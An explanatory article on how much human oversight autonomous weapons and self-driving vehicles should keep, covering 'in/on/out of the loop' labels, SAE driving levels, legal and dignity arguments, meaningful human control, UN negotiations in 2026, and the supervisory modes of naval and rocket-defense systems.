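# How much human oversight AI-controlled weapons and vehicles should keep, including when communication fails or operators tire

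## What it means to oversee a machine that acts by itself

Human oversight of autonomous machines is the control people keep over weapons and vehicles whose software can find a route, recognize objects and act without a person directing each step. A person may approve each action, watch and step in when something goes wrong, or set limits beforehand and let the machine work within them. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Militaries, carmakers and regulators disagree about how much control is enough, partly because they use the same terms in different senses.

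### Sensing, interpreting, deciding, acting

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this circuit a loop because each action changes the next measurement. The phrase "human in the loop" is also decades old. *The End of the Loop*, an article by a US Army lawyer, reports that a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without (DiNapoli, 2026).

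A self-driving car or a guided weapon runs through a longer version of the same circuit. It acquires information, analyzes it, selects an action and carries it out. Designers can automate each of these four functions separately and to a different degree, which is the basis of the framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). A night-vision display in a car automates only some of the acquiring. A collision warning also automates some of the analysis but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking performs all four functions for a second or two.

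For the question of how far to automate a step, the usual yardstick is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Delayed signals and murky pictures made such machines clumsy to steer by hand, so it was attractive to let an operator give short orders and have a computer on board work out the movements. In the simplified wording that Parasuraman and his co-authors later used, the scale runs like this:

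- Level 1: the computer offers no help.
- Levels 2 to 4: the computer lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Levels 7 to 9: the computer acts, and informs the person always, or only on request, or only when its own program calls for it.
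- Level 10: the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 may be a few lines of code, but it means that an unanswered message lets the machine go ahead instead of stopping it.

One machine can rate near the top of the scale for sensing and at level 5 for choosing actions, so no single level describes its autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) reached the same conclusion about weapons in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, arguing that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one names the task. They compare a land mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once set, but nobody would regulate them alike. A weapon's tasks include finding and tracking possible targets, choosing among them, timing the shot, homing in and detonating, and some of these matter much more than others for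 human control.

The scales describe how designers divide work between people and machines better than they describe how people then behave. Replying to a colleague's critique of such models, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in real ones.

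### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three labels summarize all this by the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, no person can intervene once the machine is under way. These labels describe a machine's design, whereas *prior authorization* is a person's decision, before launch, about what the machine may do, where and for how long.

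Suppose an army sends a drone to find and strike a vehicle-mounted radar that guides air-defense missiles. The drone flies to a search area, picks up a radar signal, turns toward it and points a camera. Software compares the picture with stored images of the vehicle and finds a match. Every version of the drone works the same way up to this point.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture and the position to an operator and circles while it waits for an answer. The operator checks that the picture shows the radar and not a civilian truck with an antenna, looks for people nearby, and approves or refuses the attack. If the operator does not answer, or if jamming cuts the radio, the drone does not attack.

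When the person is on the loop, the drone instead reports that it has found a match and will dive in, say, twenty seconds. The operator sees the same picture and can press a key to abort. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead. It also goes ahead if the radio fails, unless the designers have programmed the drone to break off when it loses contact.

With the person out of the loop, the operator launches the drone and cannot call it back. The drone then searches for a target, matches it and strikes without further human input. If the radar crew parks beside a clinic ten minutes after launch, the drone can take the clinic into account only if its software can detect it and has instructions for that situation.

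Any of these designs can include prior authorization. The commander might allow the drone to attack one model of radar, inside one valley, for forty minutes, and require it to come down in an empty field if it finds nothing. If an operator must still approve the strike, these limits restrict what the operator can approve. If nobody can recall the drone, the limits and the decision to launch are the last human judgments about the attack. Their value then depends on how tightly the commander set the limits and how quickly conditions on the ground change. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires testing that such weapons stay within limits of time and area.

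Existing hardware comes close to this example. The manufacturer of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that loiters over an area and dives onto radars, describes it as fully autonomous, and the US Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts count it as a lethal autonomous weapon. Authorizing force in advance is also older than AI. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive, describes a future missile that uses image-recognition software to search for an aircraft after launch, when nobody can overrule it. In Horowitz's account, a commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired, as with today's radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a smarter seeker. That comparison holds best when the launching pilot has already picked out the aircraft, and less well for the weapon Scharre and Sayler (2016)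 describe, which chooses its own targets over a wide area within preset parameters. The person who launches such a weapon may not know what it will hit.

### Why the labels slip

People who use these labels seldom say whether the loop covers one shot, one mission or a whole campaign, and the same weapon's label depends on which they mean. A British military-ethics training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a chosen patch of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the interception. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to fire, but no human is in the loop if it covers only the last stretch of flight. The US military's definitions settle this case by convention,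 counting a "fire and forget" missile as having a human in the loop so long as an operator selected the target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The same problem arises with cars. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. If the loop is the whole job of driving, the driver is in it, because the driver still steers and switches the system on. But if the loop is only managing speed and distance, the driver is on it, because the driver is watching a machine do that work. The US Air Force's planned drone wingmen are even harder to classify. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot who directs them to someone calling plays in football, and DiNapoli asks whether calling the play puts a person in the loop. Some would not count the pilot even as a supervisor. Anders Fogh Rasmussen,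 the former head of NATO, has classed a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

All three labels can apply to the radar-hunting drone in one afternoon. A general who approves each day's list of missions is in the loop of the campaign. A controller who can cancel the sortie until the drone enters the search area is on the loop of the mission. The strike itself may have no human supervision, which would leave people out of the loop. A spokesman and a critic could therefore disagree about whether a human is in the loop and both be telling the truth. The label can also change while a machine is running. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that has protected US warships since 1980, normally fires under an operator's direct control, Horowitz explains, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can handle.

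Even when "the loop" means the decision to fire a single shot, an approval proves only that somebody gave it. DiNapoli objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of the person's part. It covers an operator who studies the drone's picture for two minutes, knows the area and has refused three earlier matches. It also covers one who sees a blurred image for four seconds, has approved every match that day and could not name the software's usual mistakes. Both press the same button and leave the same log entry. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists what meaningful control would require: a conscious and informed decision, enough information about the target, weapon and setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained people.

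Horowitz and DiNapoli would both drop the loop language, but they disagree about what should replace it. Horowitz prefers "human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. DiNapoli argues for "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has long opposed on the grounds that it implies closer supervision than many existing weapons get. Delegations at UN talks in March 2026 were still sharply divided over the wording, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The old labels still work if one names the action each time, as in "a human in the loop for every strike".

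### The levels of driving automation

Road vehicles have a more exact vocabulary. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into six levels. The current edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021), defines the levels by which parts of the driving the person and the system each perform.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the software cannot cope |
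|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Person | Person | Person, already driving |
| 1: Driver assistance | Person, with software handling steering or speed | Person | Person, at any moment |
| 2: Partial automation | Person, with software handling steering and speed | Person | Person, at any moment |
| 3: Conditional automation | Software, in limited conditions | Software | Person, on request |
| 4: High automation | Software, in limited conditions | Software | Software |
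| 5: Full automation | Software, in all conditions | Software | Software |

The big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour on a motorway, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, because the software does not reliably detect and respond to everything on the road and may fail without warning. At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay ready to take over. When the software signals for the person to take over, it keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes the wheel or stops the car. At Level 4 the software must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, meaning a stable stopped state, such as parked on the shoulder with hazard lights flashing. Some Level 3 cars can do that when a shoulder is free. They stay at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee it, as SAE committee chair Barbara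 Wendling explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

The levels describe the role a design gives a person, which may differ from what the person does. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it, which is the same problem as with the approval button. Level 3 also fits none of the loop labels well, because its user neither approves nor monitors the car's actions but must take control when the car alerts them.

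Carmakers have been moving away from that arrangement. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same. The systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Both companies are focusing on hands-free systems that leave the driver responsible, which the industry markets as "Level 2+". Wendling rejects that name because, in her view, a person either must pay attention or need not, with nothing in between.

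### Remote driving and remote assistance

People in a distant operations center may still help operate a driverless car, in one of two ways. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. In *remote assistance*, the person gives it information or advice while the software keeps driving.

Wendling describes a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle on a street where passing means crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals the operations center. A remote driver would look through the car's cameras and steer it around the obstacle with a joystick. A remote assistant would send an instruction on how to pass, and the car would carry out the maneuver, using its own sensors to watch for traffic. Wendling classifies a car that depends on the remote driver as Level 3, because a person performs the fallback, and a car that needs only the instruction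 as Level 4. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) points out that SAE does not count remote driving as automated driving.

Remote driving also tolerates less delay in the radio connection than remote assistance does. If the picture reaches a remote driver half a second late, a car at 50 km/h has already moved about seven meters. The same delay is usually acceptable when a remote assistant is advising a stationary car, because the software handles whatever happens in that half second. The assistant can still give bad advice, however, and the work now has its own standards. In August 2026 the industry consortium AVSC (2026) published guidance on training, testing and retraining remote assistants, with sections on the design of their screens and on their well-being.

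### What live oversight needs

Oversight while the machine is acting, whether by approval, by veto or from an operations center, depends on three conditions.

A person overseeing a machine needs a working link to it. A driver has one by being in the car. A drone operator depends on a radio signal that an enemy will try to jam, and a remote assistant depends on a mobile network.

A supervisor needs enough time to see what is happening, judge it and send an order back. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have supervised automatic modes for attacks too fast for a person to respond to. The supervisor of such a weapon can switch it off if it goes wrong, but can hardly judge each shot.

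The person must also have attention to spare, which is hard to guarantee because the better the machine works, the less there is to attend to. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator can also have too much to do, as when one person is responsible for a dozen drones and three of them find a match in the same minute.

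Much of the appeal of prior authorization is that it doesn't require a communication link, time or attention at the moment of action. It does require foresight, because the person must anticipate that a radar crew might park beside a clinic. The competing views of oversight, and the evidence for and against them, largely concern how often the link, time and attention are available, and then what burdens supervision imposes and who is responsible when the machine does harm.

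## The view that a person should decide on each attack

The most demanding position on oversight is that no weapon should strike unless a person has decided on that attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organization that watches over the laws of war, defends a version of it. So do Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many governments. They want a treaty that bans the autonomous weapons they consider worst and restricts the others so closely that users still decide, in substance, what gets hit. Few of them ask for a person to approve every shot.

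The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use. The ICRC writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles could therefore stay in service.

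Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people, but the other category it would ban is weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, as Anews reported. That wording could cover a predictable weapon whose operators don't understand it. Human Rights Watch cares more than most about uses outside war. In September 2026, diplomats narrowed a draft text from all international law to the laws of war alone, which left out the human rights law that governs how police and border guards may use force. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted the change among the losses.

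### Judging the particular case

The legal argument rests on two rules of war. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm. A commander might lawfully accept a risk to a farmhouse to destroy a headquarters, but have to refuse the same risk to destroy one parked truck.

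The argument then runs:

1. An attack is lawful only if it satisfies both rules.
2. Whether it does so depends on facts about one place at one moment, such as whether a soldier is surrendering.
3. Software can match objects with stored patterns, but it cannot reliably read such facts or weigh civilian lives against military advantage.
4. So a person must make the judgment, close enough to the attack for the facts still to hold.

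ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the second premise with a civilian bus. The bus is a lawful target while an army uses it to move troops, but stops being one when the troops get off and it goes back to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same on both trips, so a weapon that recognizes it from a stored picture would attack it on either one.

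A person's status as a lawful target can change faster than a vehicle's. The law protects a soldier from the moment he surrenders or can no longer fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not seriously risk breaking the law. The most plausible exception may be a sentry gun on a sealed border where no civilian should ever be. Even there, a sensor might misidentify a defector as an intruder, and North Korean soldiers have defected by walking south across such a border.

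The best objection is that the fourth premise does not follow, because a person can make the judgment earlier and choose circumstances in which the facts will still hold. For example, an air-defense radar alone on a plateau that is a lawful target at noon will almost certainly still be one at 12:30. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long raised a different objection, that soldiers break the laws of war out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and a machine without these might break them less often. He conceded, however, that teaching a machine to recognize targets well enough was a daunting problem.

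The ICRC accepts the point about timing. Its working paper would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, which are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. The weapons could not target the bus at all. This rule handles distinction better than proportionality, because a tank beside a clinic is still a military objective, but whether anyone may attack it depends on the expected harm to the clinic. Limits on area and duration are meant to address this problem. The ICRC and people who would rely more widely on prior authorization disagree mainly about whether those limits can do so.

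The ICRC disputes the hope that machines would fight more humanely, saying that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This only slightly weakens Arkin's argument, because people still chose most of the targets in those wars. The outcomes are therefore little evidence of what a machine would do alone.

### The dignity argument

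In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let an autonomous weapon decide whom to kill, even if it obeyed the law perfectly and saved lives on average. He thought that a person somewhere had to make the decision and bear moral responsibility for each life taken.

He argues that killing a person can respect that person's worth only if somebody has considered whether they should die and has accepted the weight of deciding. Software can do neither, because it compares sensor readings with a target profile and acts on a match. He concludes that when software makes the choice, the killing wrongs the victim even if it was accurate and lawful, because nobody considered whether they should die.

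The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from human rights law in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). People have a right not to be killed arbitrarily. Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a person with the proper authority has judged it warranted, and that this person may not delegate the judgment to an automatic process. The argument is modeled on courts. Most people would object to a machine convicting defendants without a judge, even if its record were excellent, because the accused is owed a hearing by someone who can understand the case.

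One objection is that people killed in war rarely receive this much consideration. A gunner who shells a line of trees does not know who is under them, and a submarine crew that fires a torpedo does not weigh the life of each sailor on the other ship. If those deaths are compatible with human dignity, it is hard to say why deaths chosen by a machine would not be. If they are not, the complaint is against war in general. The objection is stronger if machines turn out to kill fewer civilians, because requiring a human decision would then lead to more civilian deaths for the sake of treating those killed with more respect.

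Defenders reply that the gunner chose to fire on those trees at that moment, knowing that people would die there, and could have refused. Someone who releases a drone to hunt fighters across a city for a week has chosen only a description of the targets, and the drone selects the people. This reply is strong when the weapon has that much range and time, but it weakens as both shrink. Sending a drone to attack any soldiers it finds in one trench in the next minute is hard to distinguish from firing a shell into the trench.

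Heyns's argument, if accepted in full, also applies to some weapons the ICRC would allow. The ban in the ICRC's working paper covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim. Under certain conditions, the ICRC would still allow a drone to pick out and strike a tank, even though it would be picking out the crew as well. Someone who accepts Heyns's reasoning would need to explain why attacking people inside a tank is different from attacking them outside one.

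Some governments have adopted the moral argument. Egypt's delegate told a General Assembly committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

### Reliability, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The third argument concerns only present AI. Anyone who uses a weapon must be able to foresee roughly how it will behave, but present AI sometimes fails in ways that nobody foresaw, especially in surroundings unlike those of its training and testing. Such a failure can kill if no person can step in. Therefore, nobody should yet field AI weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

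In a well-known demonstration of these failures, Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle with a shell pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from most angles (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Image software has improved a great deal since then, but enemies have a stronger motive than researchers to find such patterns.

The best-known use of the argument came in a dispute between Anthropic and the US military. Anthropic had supplied the military with its Claude models on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply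 not reliable enough" to power them, and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But it held that the law already sets the limits and that no company should dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. So the two sides were arguing mainly about who may forbid such weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington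 declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons still allowed many other military uses. The US military used one of the company's chatbots to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. That use is compatible with the exclusion if people decided on the strikes. But the targets averaged about one every 86 seconds, and evidence is needed to show how much checking people do at that pace. The Pentagon is revising its 2023 directive, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. Trump ordered the revision in June, and the department had not released it by late September.

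The reliability argument is a weak basis for lasting rules because it no longer applies once a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. It may also apply to fewer weapons than it appears to, since the failings of a general-purpose language model are poor evidence about a missile seeker built to recognize one type of radar.

Its supporters answer that a low average error rate is the wrong test. Soldiers make different mistakes, but drones running the same software share a blind spot, and an enemy who finds it can exploit it in all of them at once. Testers also cannot try out tricks that an enemy will invent only after the war has begun. This is a strong reason to demand proof before anyone deploys such weapons, but it does not support a permanent ban. The ICRC and the campaigners need the legal or moral argument for that.

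### From a slogan to two conditions

The demand for *meaningful human control* began as a challenge to the British government's assurance that its weapons would always remain under human control. In 2013, Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, asked what sort of control that was and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly among diplomats. Governments that couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon was could still discuss what people should do, and each could interpret "meaningful" to fit its own practice.

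Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 list of requirements partly defined "meaningful human control." In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a more fundamental account from a theory of free will. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory to machines and the organizations around them, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

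- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behavior would differ accordingly.
- *Tracing*: the outcome must lead back to at least one person, among the designers or the users, who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

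Suppose the drone from the earlier example is sent to attack a radar on an open plateau. Surveillance teams have watched the site for a week and seen no civilians within five kilometers. The drone may attack only that radar model, on the plateau, during a twenty-minute period, and it breaks off if its camera detects a person outside the compound or a vehicle it cannot identify. The commander has attended its trials on similar ground and knows that it confuses certain trucks with the radar. After confirming that no such trucks are near, the commander signs the order, and the drone strikes without further human approval.

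This strike meets both conditions. It meets the tracking condition because a shepherd's arrival would have changed what the drone did in the way the commander's reasons require. It meets the tracing condition because the commander understood the weapon and knew she would be responsible for the result.

In a hypothetical case, an operator must approve each drone attack in a crowded town. The drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a target and sends the operator a close-up of an antenna on its roof rack, cropped so tightly that it leaves out the red crescent on the vehicle's side. The operator has heard that the software is 95 percent accurate but not that the figure comes from desert trials. He approves the attack, and the drone destroys the ambulance.

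Tracking fails because the one fact that should have stopped the attack could not affect either the software or the operator. Tracing also fails because nobody knew both that the software performed poorly in towns and that it would be used in one. The engineers knew only the first, the commander knew only the second, and the operator knew neither. Who should be held responsible for the deaths is a separate dispute, but the operator's approval did not put the attack under human control.

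The two strikes count against requiring a person to decide on each attack, since the strike without an approval comes out better. Supporters can answer that plateaus are rare and that most wars reach towns, where only someone looking at the scene is likely to notice what matters. The conditions are also hard to enforce, because tracking concerns what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose, and no set of trials covers them all. The theory also treats control as a matter of degree, which leaves open how much is enough.

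### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that make decisions by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to discuss what an agreement might contain. On the night of September 4, 2026, it adopted a non-binding set of "elements". They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply, call for control and human judgment to ensure compliance, and include measures on testing, risk and accountability. The group's chair explained them during preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, according to an automatic transcript.

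Whether the description covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers built it for. In another United Nations transcript, the chair also explained how a commander's choice of target affects this. If the commander has personally identified a particular formation, that formation counts as a specific group of targets, which can exclude the weapon from the description. If the commander names only a class of target, such as one model of radar, and leaves the weapon to identify objects in that class, the description still covers the weapon. It therefore covers the radar-hunting drone even when the drone's search area is small.

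Human Rights Watch reported that on the last day, after objections led by Russia and the United States, the group cut the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to design and development, and to ethics. The two delegations also removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to the Post's account in IANS. Of all the provisions, that one came closest to requiring a human decision on each attack. The ICRC's two main additions, the ban on weapons that target people and the limit to military objectives by nature, were already missing from the draft it commented on in August.

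Turkey then stated for the record that, in its view, the references to control in the remaining text do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon and allow functions within limits that a person has authorized beforehand. Under that reading, a supporter of prior authorization could sign the text without changing anything.

Russia opposes a treaty because it considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. The delegate accepted that human control matters for obeying the law, but said that states should choose the forms and methods of that control. He added that autonomous weapons could do much to reduce the harm from attacks.

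The United States also starts from existing law and prefers guidelines to a treaty, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). At the same September meeting, the American delegate praised the new text and asked for more time on how existing rules apply to these weapons in detail and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate also wanted states to compare their national practices. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that the American plan to draft non-binding guidelines would take five years.

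The American questions are legitimate, and France also listed the review of modified weapons as a gap. But more detail on existing law would not give the ICRC what it wants, which is a rule against sending autonomous weapons to attack buses at all. Existing law already forbids attacking the bus once the troops have left, and the ICRC openly argues for going further.

In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The ICRC rightly cites the figure as proof of demand, but a vote to negotiate does not commit a government to any particular degree of human control. Only 76 states had backed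 negotiations during the Geneva talks by early September.

The treaty's five-yearly Review Conference met from November 16. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to order a year of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers. The conference president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

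Early on November 21 the conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, and a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement that kept binding rules possible, Anews reported. Any single party can still block the result. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as an alternative forum, where a majority could start negotiations without the consent of the five states that voted no. Those states, which include two of the countries most able to build the weapons, could then stay out of the treaty.

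## The view that a person should watch and be able to stop the machine

A weapon that needs approval for every shot does not fire when its operator fails to answer. A drone hunting a parked radar then misses an opportunity, but if a warship's gun does not fire at an incoming missile, the crew can die. Supporters of keeping a human on the loop start from this difference. With a veto, a person can stop a mistaken shot without having to approve every one.

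Weapons that a person watches and can stop are most common and least disputed in defense against missiles, shells and drones. At least 89 countries have automatic air-defense systems, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Lawfare reported that most people at a Chatham House conference on autonomous weapons agreed that such systems were necessary against sudden massed attacks. Even the Dutch peace group PAX, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepts in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that early air-defense systems raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other such weapons.

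### How crews choose a mode

Aegis, the computer system that connects radar and weapons on more than 80 US warships, has four settings for firing. Scharre (2018) describes them in *Army of None*, based on a visit to the Navy's training center. In the manual setting, sailors direct each engagement themselves. Semi-Auto works out part of the firing solution and Auto SM automates more of the process, but both still require a person to act before the ship launches a missile. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the software fires at anything that fits its parameters unless somebody stops it.

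A captain can mix these settings, for instance by requiring human action against aircraft while letting the software fire at cruise missiles. The ship's officers and senior sailors start writing the rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, months before a deployment. When they reach the region, they run the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything local would trigger the rules. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate them.

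The crew can stop Aegis from firing with a key that cuts power to the weapons. In the simulated engagements that Scharre watched, a manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. But the officer turned the key on only after the threat had appeared, and turned it off once the missile had launched. Used this way, even the most automatic setting comes close to requiring human approval, because nothing can fire until someone turns the key. In the last demonstration, the sailors destroyed their own missile in flight. A captain under attack from several directions might have to leave the key on, and would then have to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

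Phalanx, the close-range gun, gives its crew fewer choices. The operator switches it to automatic and can adjust the range of target speeds it will fire at. In the sequence described by NavWeaps, a naval reference site, the search radar picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles, and the software checks whether it is approaching, whether it could hit the ship and whether its speed is within the limits. A second radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2. It keeps firing until the target breaks up or falls, then moves to the next one. The software does not read the signals friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. A supervisor can order the gun to stop, but the order has no effect on shells already in the air.

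Accounts of Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, differ on whether software or soldiers decide when to fire. According to Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018), the shortest-range attacks leave less than 15 seconds to decide, so the software chooses while five soldiers monitor it. The Israeli military's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* describes soldiers deciding in under seven seconds whether to intercept. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes a screen that shows where each rocket will land and recommends a firing plan, which the operator can approve, replace or override. Both versions may be true at different times. SIPRI found that air defenses of this kind have one mode that requires approval and another that fires under supervision, with the choice depending on how imminent the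 threat is.

### The time budget

Whether a supervisor can really stop a shot depends first on arithmetic:

*time for the person = (detection distance ÷ closing speed) − time the interceptor needs*

The interceptor needs part of the available time to launch or aim, reach the target, and hit it far enough away that the wreckage does no damage. The person must use the rest to notice the alert, understand it, and decide. If these three steps take 5, 12 and 5 seconds, the person needs 22 seconds in all. These figures, like the speeds, distances and interceptor times in the table, are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

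| Threat | Arrives after | Interceptor needs | Left for the person | After the person's 22 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s, seen at 2 km | 40 s | 10 s | 30 s | 8 s to spare |
| Missile at 700 m/s, seen at 25 km | 36 s | 15 s | 21 s | 1 s short |
| Same missile, seen at 100 km | 143 s | 15 s | 128 s | 106 s to spare |

The slow drone and the fast missile seen at 25 km arrive at nearly the same moment, but the operator has enough time to judge the drone and not quite enough to judge the missile. The problem gets worse with more targets. If six drones appear together, the operator needs 5 seconds to notice them and then 17 seconds to assess each one. By the deadline, the operator has assessed one drone and is halfway through the second, with no time to make a meaningful decision about vetoing an attack on any of the other four.

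A veto takes as long as an approval, so putting a person on the loop instead of in it gives them no more time to judge. The only difference is that if the person is late, the machine fires instead of holding fire. The table overstates the time available because it assumes that the machine waits until the last useful moment to fire, whereas Aegis in Auto-Special fires almost at once. If the interceptor is a missile that the crew can destroy in flight, they regain some of that time.

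Preparation can shorten the 22 seconds. An Iron Dome soldier has learned what the symbols mean, and the software has already predicted the point of impact, so the soldier only has to decide whether the rocket is worth an interceptor. Seven seconds may be enough for that, but would not be enough to work out whether an unknown aircraft is an airliner with a broken radio.

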